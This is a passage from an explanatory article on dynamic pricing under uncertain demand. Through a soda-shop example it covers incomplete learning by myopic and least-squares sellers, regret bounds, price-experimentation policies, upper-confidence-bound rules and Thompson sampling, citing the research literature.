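| 50% | 0.917 | 57.5%, 52.5% | 47.7% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 0.963 | 53.3%, 51.1% | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| 65% | 0.990 | 50.9%, 50.3% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| 66.7% | 1 | 50%, 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1, the two curves' predictions converge, and each customer moves the belief less. When the belief is below 2/3, a refusal closes only about a sixth of the remaining distance, so the belief can't cross 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that it never crosses when both curves are straight lines and such an equilibrium exists.

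If the flat curve is true, a seller that starts with a 50% belief in it always gets stuck at 2/3, because its belief can't rise past that point. If the steep curve is true, the belief ends either at 2/3 or at zero, the correct answer. A seller that uses Bayes' rule can't expect its belief to rise or fall on average, so the final belief must average 50% across both possible truths. It must therefore end at 2/3 in 75% of cases and at zero in the rest. The flat curve is true in half of all cases, and the seller gets stuck in all of those, so it must also get stuck in half of the cases where the steep curve is true.

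In this example, how often a myopic seller gets stuck depends on the seller's starting belief and on which curve is true. A seller who starts with a 10% belief in the flat curve gets stuck about 6% of the time if the steep curve is true, but every time if the flat curve is true. A seller who starts at 80% gets stuck half the time if the flat curve is true and every time if the steep curve is true. The seller never learns the truth after starting below 2/3 when the flat curve is true, or above 2/3 when the steep curve is true.

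Harrison and colleagues also simulated 10,000 sequences of customers for a seller starting at even odds, with each curve true half the time. Compared with always charging the best price, the seller had lost the equivalent of 14.5 customers' revenue after 250 customers and 27.4 after 500. The loss over the second 250 customers was therefore about 5.2% of the best revenue. This is close to the 5% average that the odds above predict, since the seller always loses 6% under the flat curve and loses 8% half the time under the steep one. Harrison and colleagues prove that whenever a policy isn't certain to find the true curve, and the uninformative price isn't the best one, the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers.

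### Why beliefs drift toward the trap

The seller's belief is pulled toward 2/3, though the table doesn't make this obvious. Near 2/3, about half of customers buy, and a sale moves the belief away roughly as far as a refusal moves it closer. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) explains the pull as a "stochastic ratchet effect". In the two-curve example, just below 2/3, a refusal multiplies the distance to the trap by about 0.84 and a sale multiplies it by about 1.16. One of each, in either order, leaves 0.84 × 1.16 ≈ 0.974 of the original distance. The distance shrinks because equal percentage losses and gains don't cancel, just as an investment that falls 16% and then rises 16% ends below where it began.

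Loertscher and McLennan use this mechanism to extend the result to any finite number of possible demand curves. The seller's price must change fairly smoothly with its belief, because if a small change in belief causes a large change in price, the next customer provides more information and can push the belief further from the trap. With three or more curves, no barrier stops the belief from moving sideways past the trap, and enough sideways movement prevents it from settling there.

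Their paper also explains how patience helps. A seller with a small discount factor can still get trapped, because it prices almost like a myopic one. In McLennan's example, a seller who values the future nearly as much as the present should never linger near the uninformative price. As its belief changes, its optimal price jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other.

These traps are typical only when the seller sees two possible outcomes, such as a sale or a refusal. If two demand curves predict that the same share of visitors will buy at $3 but differ on how many of those buyers will take two cans, a seller who records quantities could tell them apart. Loertscher and McLennan note an exception that applies to many real shops. A seller that has charged one price for years has already ruled out every demand curve that doesn't fit sales at that price. The remaining curves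 all predict the same sales there, so the seller learns almost nothing more by keeping that price.

### Fitting a line to past sales

Few sellers have two candidate curves and a probability for each. More commonly, a myopic seller fits a straight line to past sales by minimizing the sum of squared errors, bases its price on that line, and refits the line after each sale. Researchers call this greedy iterated least squares.

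The method came out of research on controlling uncertain systems, including doses of medicine. In 1974, John Taylor showed that it finds the true value when a linear model has one unknown number. In 1976, he and T. W. Anderson simulated a model with two unknowns and conjectured that the method would work there too. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved the conjecture with a counterexample in which prices or doses can get stuck at the edge of the allowed range.

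Suppose the soda shop's true demand averages 9 − 2p cans a day at a price of p dollars, so the best price is $2.25, and its agent may not charge more than $4. The agent tries $2 one day and $3 the next. On average it would sell five cans at $2 and three at $3, but by bad luck it sells one and two. The fitted line slopes upward, so the agent charges the maximum. At $4 it sells an average of one can a day, and as those days accumulate the line tilts down, but only to a loss of 0.2 cans per extra dollar. The best price on that line is $4.50, still above the maximum, so the agent keeps charging $4. It takes in an average of $4 a day, when it could take in $10.13 by charging $2.25.

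den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proved that greedy pricing can fail in this way when the seller must learn both the level of demand and its response to price. The price limits aren't the only cause. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, showed that a seller can also get stuck in the middle of the range, for reasons similar to those in the two-curve example.

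### Growing more confident without getting closer

Suppose the same shop tries $2 and $4 instead, with average sales of five cans and one. It happens to sell four and two, one can away from the average each time. The fitted line is 6 − p, which has a best price of $3, so the agent charges $3 and expects to sell three cans a day. True demand at $3 is 9 − 6 = 3, so on average the agent sells what it predicted.

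The agent correctly forecasts sales at $3, but $3 is the wrong price. It estimates that each extra dollar reduces sales by one can a day when the true figure is two, so it earns 11% less than it could. Sales at $3 don't contradict its estimated demand line. *Multi-armed bandits in dynamic pricing* (den Boer, 2016) describes such estimates as wrong even though the data "confirm" them.

For any price P in the shop's range, the line that passes through true sales at P with a slope of −(9 − 2P)/P makes P look like the best price. That line is the true demand curve only at $2.25. A seller who must learn two numbers can therefore make a continuous range of self-confirming mistakes, whereas the seller with two candidate curves could make only one.

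The formula for the precision of a fitted slope shows why more sales don't help. If the prices were fixed in advance, then

variance of the slope = (variance of daily sales at a given price) / (sum of squared distances of past prices from their average)

We can take the variance of daily sales to be 3, which is reasonable for a shop that sells about three cans a day to customers who arrive independently. After the days at $2 and $4, the average price is $3 and the sum of squared deviations from it is 1 + 1 = 2. A day at $3 adds zero to this sum. The next table shows the standard errors if the shop then charges $3 every day.

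| Days so far | Standard error of average sales at $3 | Standard error of the slope, in cans per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.2 |

After a thousand days, the agent can estimate almost exactly how many cans it sells at $3, but its estimate of how sales change with price is no better than it was after two days. A 95% confidence interval for the number of cans lost per extra dollar runs from −1.4 to 3.4. Even if we rule out the negative values, the best price could be anything from about $1.94 upward. An agent that evaluates itself by its sales forecasts would appear to improve every month, and an LLM agent that had written "$3 is the right price" in its notes could find apparent support for it in each day's sales.

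A greedy agent that refits the line each night wouldn't charge exactly $3, because chance sales would shift its estimates and therefore its price. But these price changes shrink as data accumulate. By a rough calculation, the sum of squared distances would still be in single digits after a thousand days, compared with 1,000 for a shop that alternated between $2 and $4. The formula also overstates how much the price changes improve the estimates, because the agent chose these prices in response to earlier chance sales. Den Boer quotes a bound that allows for this, in which the squared error of the estimates after t periods is at most of the order of log t divided by this sum. The bound therefore guarantees that the estimates converge to the true values only if the sum grows faster than log t.

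Keskin and Zeevi describe the process as a vicious cycle. A price near the uninformative one produces weak evidence, which hardly changes the estimate, so the seller sets another price near the uninformative one.

### Proofs and simulations with least squares

Keskin and Zeevi's 2017 paper analyzes a simpler version with one unknown number, θ. In each period the decision maker chooses x and observes θx plus random noise. For a shop, x can be the difference between today's price and a price whose average sales the seller already knows, and the observation is the resulting change in sales. At x = 0 the seller observes only noise, which contains no information about θ. If the seller's estimate of θ ever makes x = 0 look like the best choice, the seller will keep choosing it, because the new observations give no reason to change the estimate.

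They prove that with normally distributed noise, and for a broad class of rules for turning estimates into choices, greedy estimation converges to this uninformative estimate with positive probability, whatever the true θ. Either the sum of the squared x values grows without limit and the estimate converges to the truth, or the sum stays finite and the estimate converges to the uninformative value.

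In their simulation, θ was 2.5 and the rule set x to the current estimate minus 1, which puts the trap at an estimate of 1. The first choice was x = 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3, so a first observation half a standard deviation below average was enough to put the estimate at the trap. Of 2,000 runs, 20% settled there within 10,000 periods and were still there after 30,000.

A seller can stay stuck even when the market changes. In another simulation, Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back, repeatedly, and again 20% of runs got stuck. A seller near the trap hardly varies its choices, so it can't detect the change. The estimate does escape if θ keeps moving away from the trap fast enough.

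Their 2014 paper covers the case of the bank, which knows its average sales at one long-standing price, the "incumbent price." Such a seller has only the slope of demand left to learn, and more sales at the incumbent price reveal nothing about it. A soda shop that knows it sells three cans at $3 gets stuck if it estimates a slope of one can per dollar, the same false line as before. In the simulation, true demand was 1.1 − 0.5p, and the seller knew that demand at a price of 1 was 0.6. Over a million periods, the loss from greedy pricing grew in proportion to time, while the loss from a version that forced the price to keep changing grew logarithmically.

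Some sellers lose much more than others by getting stuck. In that simulation the best price was 1.1, so a seller stuck at the incumbent price of 1 lost under 1% of revenue, compared with 11% for the soda shop stuck at $3. A loss that small takes a very long time to matter to a shop with few customers.

Den Boer suspects that this failure is nearly universal when two numbers are unknown. He reports that greedy estimates always seem to converge, but with probability zero to the true values. This was still an unproved conjecture in 2016. It is consistent with the 20% in Keskin and Zeevi's simulation, because a model with one unknown has only one price where the seller can get stuck, while the soda shop can get stuck at any price. The seller can still end up close to the best price, since some of the false lines are nearly right.

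### When myopic pricing does learn

A myopic seller avoids these traps if it never charges an uninformative price. Keskin and Zeevi prove that, in their one-number model, greedy estimation is certain to find the true value if the seller knows enough in advance to rule out the uninformative estimate.

Taylor's early success fits this pattern. In his model the seller knows exactly what demand would be at a price of zero. If the soda shop knew that nine people a day would take a free can, it could learn about the slope from sales at any positive price. Only a price of zero would be uninformative, and no greedy seller would choose it. Keskin and Zeevi consider the assumption artificial, since real sellers rarely know how many people would take their product for free. The shop could also learn at any price if it knew the slope instead. If it knew that each extra dollar reduces daily sales by two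 cans, it could estimate the height of the demand line, and the estimate would improve even if the price never changed.

In 2012, Josef Broder and Paat Rusmevichientong studied a related case in which the possible demand curves never cross. Every price is then informative, and the smallest achievable loss grows only logarithmically with the number of customers.

A myopic seller doesn't always get stuck when the demand curves cross. Harrison and colleagues give a second example with two S-shaped curves. Under one, almost everybody buys at a price of 0.5 and almost nobody at 1.5. Under the other, demand falls slowly, and the best price is 3.13. A compromise price such as 2 would earn almost nothing under the first curve, so when the seller thinks the curves are about equally likely, expected revenue has two peaks, one near each curve's best price. The myopic seller charges the price at the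 higher peak. As its belief in the second curve passes 54%, its price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, where the curves cross. In simulations, the seller's total loss leveled off at about 3.8 customers' worth of revenue. For most of the demand curves the researchers tried, however, the myopic seller could get stuck.

Limited stock can also force a seller to learn. An airline with a fixed number of seats should change its price as departure approaches and seats sell, even if it knows demand perfectly. Den Boer reports that greedy pricing performs well here because the price keeps moving for reasons unrelated to learning, and the squared error of the estimates falls at a rate of about log t / t. The soda shop restocks its fridge every night, so it doesn't have this reason to change its price.

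## Price experimentation and what it costs

Price experimentation means deliberately changing prices to learn about demand. It keeps a seller out of the traps described above, but a test price usually earns less than the price that looks best, and no policy avoids that cost altogether.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Keskin and Zeevi prove a lower limit on regret for a seller who faces linear demand and knows neither its level nor its slope. For any pricing policy, at least one demand line the seller considered possible leads to regret of at least c√T over T periods, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on T. This is a worst-case limit, and a seller whose first guess happens to be right loses nothing.

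The proof works because one quantity measures both what the seller loses and what it learns. In the soda shop, the steps are:

1. Each period's loss is the slope times the squared distance from the best price, so the total loss is the slope times S, the sum of those squared distances.
2. The true line, 9 − 2p, has rivals that cross it exactly at the best price of $2.25. One is 6.75 − p, which also predicts 4.5 cans there but has a best price of about $3.38. Sales at $2.25 can't tell the two lines apart. At a price x dollars away, their predictions differ by x cans, so the evidence from each day grows with x², and the evidence from many days grows with S.
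3. Each new price is in effect an estimate of the best price, and no estimate can be more accurate than the evidence allows. The expected squared distance between the next price and the best one is at least K/(S + k), where K and k are constants.
4. S therefore rises by at least K/(S + k) every period. A quantity that grows more slowly the larger it gets, in this proportion, grows like the square root of time. So does the loss.

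A seller that stayed very close to the best price would keep S small but would lack the evidence it needs to stay close.

For a rough estimate, we can count each visitor as one period and leave out k, which represents what the seller knew at the start. The minimum loss is then about p*σ√(T/2), where p* is the best price and σ is the standard deviation of one visitor's decision to buy or not. At $2.25, half of the shop's visitors buy, so σ is 0.5.

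| Visitors | Revenue at the best price | Rough minimum loss | Loss from staying at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $112.50 | $8 (7%) | $12.50 (11%) |
| 10,000 | $11,250 | $80 (0.7%) | $1,250 (11%) |

The minimum loss depends heavily on the constant. The one in Keskin and Zeevi's proof is much smaller than the one I used in the table, partly because it allows for what the shop already knows. If the shop never charges less than $1 and knows the slope to within a factor of two, their formula puts the minimum loss at no more than 88 cents for 100 visitors and $8.80 for 10,000. The square-root rate is more dependable than the constant. With a hundred times as many visitors, the total loss is ten times as large and the loss per visitor is a tenth as large.

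### Test prices in growing cycles

Several policies achieve this rate, or nearly so. The simplest, from Broder and Rusmevichientong's *Dynamic Pricing Under a General Parametric Choice Model* (2012), keeps testing separate from ordinary selling. The seller picks a few test prices in advance and works in cycles. In cycle number h, it does the following:

1. Charge each test price to one customer.
2. Find the demand curve that makes the test customers' decisions so far most probable.
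3. Charge the best price under that curve to the next h customers.

Tests become rarer because the cycles get longer. With two test prices, the seller tests on 24 of the first 100 customers and 278 of the first 10,000.

Suppose the soda shop uses $1.50 and $3 as its test prices. Each is 75 cents from the best price and loses an average of 12.5 cents per visitor, so 278 tests cost about $35. The shop also loses money on its other visitors because its estimate of the best price is imperfect. By my calculation, that loss is about $1.25 divided by h per visitor after h rounds of tests. Cycle h has h of these other visitors, so estimation errors cost about $1.25 in every cycle. Over 10,000 visitors, the total loss is about $200, or 1.8% of the best revenue.

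The policy keeps regret from growing faster than √T and works for several shapes of demand curve besides straight lines, but the seller must know which family the true curve belongs to. The policy also wastes data, because its estimates use only data from test customers. The price never settles, since the seller keeps returning to the same test prices.

### Keeping the price away from its own average

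Den Boer and Zwart's policy, controlled variance pricing, has no separate test periods. It charges the price that looks best unless that price falls within a "taboo interval" around the average of all past prices, in which case it charges the best-looking price outside the interval. The interval is just wide enough to keep the variance of past prices above a minimum, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t periods. With their constant set to 1, the interval extends about 22 cents either side of the average after 100 periods and 7 cents after 10,000.

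In the last section, the soda shop got stuck at $3 because its false line, 6 − p, fitted sales at that price perfectly. Under controlled variance pricing, if the average price were still $3 after 100 days, the shop would have to charge about $2.78 or $3.22. At those prices, true demand differs from the false line by about a fifth of a can a day, so evidence against the line builds up. The policy also covers the shop whose fitted line sloped upward and led it to charge the maximum price. A seller with such a nonsensical estimate goes back to whichever of its first two prices is further from the average.

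For straight-line demand with constant variance, den Boer and Zwart show that their policy's regret grows no faster than √T × log T. Their bound is slightly worse for a broader class of demand models. They also simulated 10,000 random demand curves for each of six kinds of demand. When customers made yes-or-no decisions and the chance of buying followed an S-shaped curve, their policy had lost 6.8% of the best possible revenue after 100 customers and 2.8% after 1,000. The growing-cycles policy, with one round of tests per cycle, had lost 13.5% after 100 customers and 6.8% after 1,000. But by 500 periods, the growing-cycles policy had pulled ahead in one of the six settings, straight-line demand with normally distributed noise. Den Boer and Zwart note that they hadn't tuned the growing-cycles policy's test prices.

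The main weakness is the constant that sets the interval's width, because the right value depends on how long the seller will be selling. In one of the simulated settings, the narrowest interval did best up to 100 customers, and the widest did best at 500 and 1,000. An interval that keeps shrinking is also a poor fit for a changing market, since a shop with years of history would hardly be testing prices anymore.

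Keskin and Zeevi's constrained least squares is a similar method. The seller fits a line to all past sales and finds the best price according to that line. If that price is within κ/t^(1/4) of the average past price, the seller moves it farther from the average, in the same direction, until it is exactly that distance away. With κ at 50 cents, the minimum distance is 16 cents after 100 periods and 5 cents after 10,000. Regret again grows no faster than √T × log T.

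Their more useful result is a pair of conditions that guarantee this rate for any variant of least-squares pricing:

- The sum of squared distances of past prices from their average must grow at least as fast as √t.
- The sum of squared departures from the price that looks best must grow no faster than √t.

Greedy pricing can fail the first condition, though it meets the second. A shop that tests on one visitor in 20 forever has the opposite problem. In the soda shop, such tests would cost $6,250 over a million visitors, compared with about $350 for the growing cycles. Keskin and Zeevi also simulated policies that gathered evidence too slowly or too quickly, and losses grew at similar rates in both cases. They grew like T^0.64 when the sum of squared distances grew like t^(1/4), which was too slow, and like T^0.70 when it grew like t^(3/4), which was too quick.

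A seller with several products also has to try different combinations of prices. A shop that always raises soda and juice prices together learns their combined effect but can't tell how much each price contributed.

### Demand that isn't a straight line

A wrong assumption about the shape of demand can make all these policies set poor prices. *Close the Gaps* (Wang, Deng and Ye, 2018) assumes only that demand is smooth and that revenue has a single peak. A seller with limited stock and a fixed season tests a grid of prices, narrows the range to an interval that very probably contains the best price, and tests a finer grid inside it. The seller repeats this until any price in the interval is nearly optimal.

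The share of revenue the seller loses shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the scale of both stock and demand. The best earlier method for such general demand tested one grid of prices and then committed to one of them, and its bound on the loss shrank only like 1/n^(1/4). At n = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two rates give losses of 1% and 10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that knowing the formula for demand is worth little to a seller with a good algorithm. But their advice to combine testing and selling applies mainly to sellers who don't know the formula. A seller who knows it and has only two numbers to estimate can do all its testing at the start and still reach the best rate, as the discussion of discounting below shows.

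### Small random changes

A seller can also add a small random amount to the price that looks best, for instance by flipping a coin to decide whether to charge 25 cents more or less. If the amount stays at 25 cents, the soda shop loses about 1.4 cents per visitor for as long as it trades. If the amount shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1/4), the total cost grows only in proportion to √T. The evidence then grows fast enough on average, but Keskin and Zeevi's theorem doesn't cover this policy as it stands, because its conditions require that growth to be certain and the random changes might by chance push the price back toward its average.

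Random price changes also aren't aimed at what the seller most needs to know. Den Boer and Zwart describe ten-period simulations by Lobo and Boyd (2003) in which an approximate plan for the whole horizon appeared to perform better than greedy pricing, with or without random changes.

Random prices have an advantage outside these models because, unlike most real price changes, they are unrelated to demand on the day. Suppose hot weather raises the soda shop's demand from 9 − 2p to 12 − 2p, and the manager charges $3.50 on hot days and $3 on cool ones. The shop sells five cans a day at the higher price and three at the lower, so an agent that fits a line to the log will predict that raising the price increases sales.

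*Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) reports a large field experiment in which a Midwestern grocery retailer charged 389,890 random shelf prices over 35 weeks, for 409 products in 82 test stores. If every store carried every product, each product's price in each store changed about once every three weeks. The paper uses these random prices to estimate price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%, and compares the results with estimates from ordinary price changes at 34 control stores. The ordinary changes weren't enough to recover the true elasticities. A pricing agent that is given years of a store's sales data may therefore have plenty of price variation and still misjudge how customers respond.

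### What a well-known price is worth

The square-root limit applies to a seller who must learn both the intercept and the slope of its demand line. A bank that has long charged one rate already knows one point on that line, and Keskin and Zeevi show that its minimum regret grows only like log T.

If the best price differs from this incumbent price, the seller keeps learning about the slope while charging the best price, so it doesn't have to give up revenue to learn. Evidence then grows in proportion to the number of customers, the squared pricing error shrinks like 1/t, and the total loss over T customers grows like log T. If the soda shop knew for certain that a third of visitors buy at $3, I estimate its loss on the t-th visitor would fall to about $1.13/t. It would lose only about $5 in total between the 100th visitor and the 10,000th.

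The seller still needs a safeguard, because greedy pricing can get stuck at the incumbent price. In Keskin and Zeevi's version of constrained least squares for this case, the seller stays at least κ/√t away from the incumbent price. If κ is $1, that distance is 10 cents after 100 periods and 1 cent after 10,000. Their result excludes the case in which the incumbent price is exactly the best one, because pricing correctly would then require the seller to stop learning. It also assumes that demand at the incumbent price is known exactly, which is reasonable for a bank with hundreds of loan applications a day but not for a shop that has served 40 people.

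A seller that knows one of two demand curves is true can do better still if it avoids the uninformative price, which was 1 in the earlier example. If it never charges between 0.9 and 1.1, the two curves' predictions always differ by at least six percentage points (59% versus 53% at a price of 0.9). Each customer then provides at least a fixed amount of evidence on average, so the chance that the seller still favors the wrong curve falls roughly geometrically. The expected losses therefore add up to a finite total, like 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, however many customers arrive. Harrison and colleagues proved this kind of result for variants of myopic pricing that avoid the uninformative price. It doesn't hold for a seller that considers every straight line possible, because however much data the seller has, some wrong lines are too close to the true one to rule out.

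### When the seller can change the price only a few times

Many shops can't reprice for every customer. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2017), in *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation*, study a seller who may change the price at most m times and knows that the true demand curve belongs to a finite list. Their policy's regret grows like the logarithm applied m times to T, the number of customers. For 10,000 customers, applying it once gives about 9.2, twice gives 2.2, and three times gives 0.8, so most of the benefit comes from the first two or three changes.

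When the seller can change the price only once, regret grows in proportion to log T. The chance of choosing the wrong curve falls exponentially with the number of test customers, so a number of tests proportional to log T cuts that chance to about 1/T. The expected loss from a wrong choice is then about one customer's revenue, and nearly all of the regret comes from the tests. A second change lets the seller run a shorter first test, use its tentative choice for a while, and then correct it. Cheung and colleagues used a version of their policy at Groupon, the daily-deals marketplace, and report a significant effect on revenue and bookings.

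This result depends heavily on the finite list. If the true curve isn't on it, the seller can settle confidently on a wrong one, and no later price change will correct the mistake.

### Sellers who value the present more

The growth rates so far apply to a seller who values a dollar next year as much as a dollar today. Feng, Dawande and colleagues (2023) add a discount factor ρ, so that a dollar earned in one period is worth ρ times a dollar earned in the period before. The minimum regret then levels off at a value of order √(1/(1 − ρ)), however long the seller keeps selling. In effect, the seller has 1/(1 − ρ) periods to learn in.

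One policy runs all its price tests first. Over T periods, the seller goes through the test prices about √((1 − ρ^T)/(1 − ρ)) times, then estimates demand and keeps the resulting price. With 40,000 periods, that is about 3 rounds of tests if ρ is 0.9 and 32 if it is 0.999. In simulations, the policy clearly beat growing cycles when ρ was very close to 1, because better early estimates benefited all later customers. Its advantage was smaller when ρ was around 0.9, and growing cycles sometimes won when the test prices happened to earn nearly the best revenue.

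Discounting matters most where customers are rare. Feng and colleagues mention that Lamborghini sold 4,296 Urus SUVs through 165 dealers in 2019, or about 26 per dealer. At that rate, a dealer would need more than a decade to make a few hundred sales.

We can treat the chance of a market change the same way. If the soda shop thinks there is a 1% chance each day that a competitor opens or the product disappears, it can expect about 100 days, or 900 visitors at nine a day, in which to use what it learns. The formula gives 30 rounds of two test prices, which takes 60 visitors, or about a week.

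### Can a shop with 200 customers afford to experiment?

A shop with 200 customers in total has little time to recover the cost of a test, so its owner might reasonably object that all of these results cover thousands of periods.

Suppose the soda shop expects 200 visitors, so the best price would earn $225. Without discounting, Feng and colleagues' rule gives about √200 ≈ 14 rounds of tests. Testing $1.50 and $3 on 28 visitors loses about $3.50 relative to the best price. The resulting estimate of the best price is still poor, with a standard error of more than 60 cents, so the shop should at least keep its final price between the two it has tested. By a rough calculation, errors in that price lose another $9 or $10 over the remaining 172 visitors. The total loss is then about $13, or 6% of the best revenue, compared with $25 if the shop stayed at $3.

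This shop should experiment, but only because its current price is so far from the best one. Under the same demand curve, a shop charging $2.50 would lose less than $3 by leaving its price alone. The test breaks even when the current price is about 55 cents from the best price. An owner who is confident of being closer than that is right to skip the test, but one who guessed the price of an unfamiliar product is probably wrong to skip it. Den Boer and Zwart's simulations also suggest a modest cost at this scale. When customers made yes-or-no decisions, their policy lost an average of about 7% to 8% of the best possible revenue after 100 customers, and about 4% to 6% after 500.

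A small shop also needs larger differences between its test prices than a large shop does. If it charged $2.90 to 100 visitors and $3.10 to the other 100, the true difference in buying rates would be 4.4 percentage points, but the standard error of the measured difference would be 6.7 points. The test would cost very little, but the shop would learn almost nothing about how price affects sales.

*Guarantees in Price Experimentation* (Malladi, 2025) offers a cautious alternative for a seller who knows only a range for the slope of demand and a minimum level of sales at some price. At each step, the seller sets the price by assuming that a price increase will reduce sales as steeply as that range allows. Sales are then at least as high as predicted, which justifies raising the price a little more.

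Suppose the soda shop knows that it would sell at least seven cans a day at $1, and that each dollar added to the price reduces daily sales by one to three cans. Assuming the worst case of three, it charges $1.67 and sells 5.7 cans a day on average, more than the five it had assumed. It then raises the price to $1.78, and with further increases the price approaches $1.80. Daily revenue rises from $7 to $9.72, which is 96% of the maximum. Malladi proves that prices and profits rise at every step under this rule, and that no other strategy has a higher guaranteed profit. If each added dollar reduces sales by between s and S units, long-run profit is at least 4sS/(s + S)² of the maximum, or 75% here.

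The seller stops short of the best price and never learns the true slope, so this is incomplete learning by choice. The rule also assumes that the seller observes average demand exactly at each price, which a shop with nine visitors a day can't do. Because the rule uses only the most recent price and quantity, chance variation would move the price up and down. After one slow day with four sales at $1.67, the shop would cut its price to $1.50, although its customers had not changed.

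## Confidence bounds for choosing among prices

Malladi's cautious seller cuts its price after one slow day because its rule doesn't measure how little one day of sales proves. Confidence intervals measure that uncertainty, and some pricing algorithms use them to choose the next price. These algorithms rank prices by the upper confidence bound, the top of the range of revenue that each price might plausibly bring in.

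### The upper-confidence-bound rule

For each price p on a short list, the seller counts the visitors who have seen it, n, and the buyers among them, s. It also keeps the total number of visitors at all prices, t. Each new visitor sees the price with the highest index, where

index = p × (s/n) + p × √(2 ln t / n)

The first term is the average revenue per visitor so far. The second is a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as more visitors see the price and grows slowly while the seller offers other prices. The general rule, UCB1, dates from 2002 and calculates the margin the same way for every option. *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments* (Misra, Schwartz and Abernethy, 2019) multiplies the margin by the price, because the same error in a buying rate costs more at a higher price. As Rawat points out, an error of five percentage points amounts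 to 50 cents a visitor at $10 and $5 a visitor at $100.

Suppose 27 people have visited the soda shop, and it has tried three prices.

| Price | Visitors | Buyers | Average revenue | Margin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 5 | 3 | $1.50 | $2.87 | $4.37 |
| $3.00 | 20 | 10 | $1.50 | $1.72 | $3.22 |
| $3.50 | 2 | 0 | $0 | $6.35 | $6.35 |

The index is highest at $3.50, so the next visitor sees that price again, although a myopic seller would drop it because it has earned nothing. If half of all visitors would pay $3.50, it would be the best of the three prices, and two refusals in a row would still happen a quarter of the time.

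If that visitor refuses too, the index falls to $5.22, and a fourth refusal lowers it to $4.54. A fifth lowers it to $4.08. The index for $2.50 is $4.42 by then, so the shop switches to $2.50. The higher price stays on the list, and the shop returns to it after enough visitors at $2.50 have narrowed the margin there. Rothschild's seller, by contrast, could abandon a good price forever after a run of refusals like this one.

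A price of $3.50 can't earn $6.35 a visitor, so these indexes are useful only for ranking. The margins are wider than they need to be. A common "tuned" version replaces the 2 under the square root with a number no larger than 1/4, which gives indexes of $2.51, $2.11 and $2.25 in the order of the table. The shop would then charge the next visitor $2.50, but if that visitor refused, it would charge the one after $3.50.

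Wide margins make the rule slow, because it can keep returning to a worse price p until the margin shrinks to half the revenue gap. That takes about 8p² ln T / Δ² visitors, where T is the total number of customers and Δ is the gap in revenue per visitor. If $3.50 earns 10 cents less than the best price and T is 10,000, that is about 90,000 visitors, nine times as many as the shop will ever have. The loss grows only logarithmically in the long run, but a small shop has too few customers to benefit from this. Chhabra and Das also found, in *Learning the Demand Curve in Posted-Price Digital Goods Auctions*, that UCB can converge slowly despite its good regret bounds.

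### How many prices to put on the list

A short list of prices may leave out every good one, and a long list leaves few visitors to test each price. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton worked out how to balance these two problems in a 2003 paper, *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*. As Rawat describes their method, the seller rounds (T / log T)^(1/4) up to a whole number, picks that many evenly spaced prices from the price range, and runs UCB1 on them.

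The fourth root comes from balancing two losses. With K prices on the grid, the best of them is within about 1/K of the true best price. Revenue is flat near its peak, so this error loses about 1/K² per customer, or T/K² in total. Finding the best of the K prices loses about K² log T, mostly because prices next to the best one are hard to tell from it. The two losses are equal when K⁴ = T / log T, and the total regret is then of order √(T log T), only slightly above the lower bound of order √T that applies to every policy.

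For the soda shop, with prices up to $4.50, the formula gives three prices for 200 customers ($1.50, $3.00 and $4.50), six for 10,000 and 17 for a million. Under the steep demand curve, the best of the three earns $1.00 a visitor, 11% less than the $1.125 earned at $2.25. A shop with 200 customers accepts that loss because it couldn't learn enough about a finer grid of prices.

*Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) notes that the square-root rate requires revenue to have one smooth peak. Otherwise, a grid price close to the best one may earn much less. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao, 2012) summarizes two other cases from Kleinberg and Leighton. If customers' limits follow no stable pattern, regret grows about like T^(2/3). If every customer has the same limit, regret grows only like log log T, because each sale or refusal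 gives information about everyone's limit.

### Thompson sampling

A seller can also handle uncertainty by choosing prices at random in proportion to how likely each is to be the best. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933. For yes-or-no purchases, the seller starts by treating every buying rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at each price. After s buyers among n visitors, Bayes' rule turns this into a bell-shaped or lopsided curve of beliefs called a Beta distribution, with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. For each visitor, the seller then does the following:

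1. Draw one buying rate at random from the Beta distribution for each price.
2. Multiply each draw by its price.
3. Charge the price with the highest result, and add the visitor's decision to the counts.

With the data in the table, the expected buying rate at $3.50 is 25%, which would bring in 88 cents a visitor, well below the expected revenue at the other two prices. But the distribution is wide, and by numerical integration a draw at $3.50 gives the highest revenue about 15% of the time. Thompson sampling therefore has about a one-in-seven chance of showing $3.50 to the next visitor, whereas the plain UCB rule would certainly show it.

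Walmart's website has used a version of this method. Rawat reports a five-week field experiment by Ganti and colleagues (2018) on a basket of roughly 5,000 items, in which Thompson sampling raised revenue per item by a statistically significant amount over the passive pricing it replaced. That version modeled each item's demand with a single unknown price elasticity instead of treating prices as separate options, so a sale at any price gave information about demand at all the others.

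### Letting one price inform another

Plain UCB and Thompson sampling ignore that demand doesn't rise with price. If at most 52% of visitors buy at $3, then at most 52% buy at $3.50, so $3.50 can earn at most $1.82 a visitor. If at least 48% buy at $3, then $3 earns at least $1.44 a visitor. The shop can then rule out all prices below $1.44 without testing them, because those prices would earn less even if every visitor bought.

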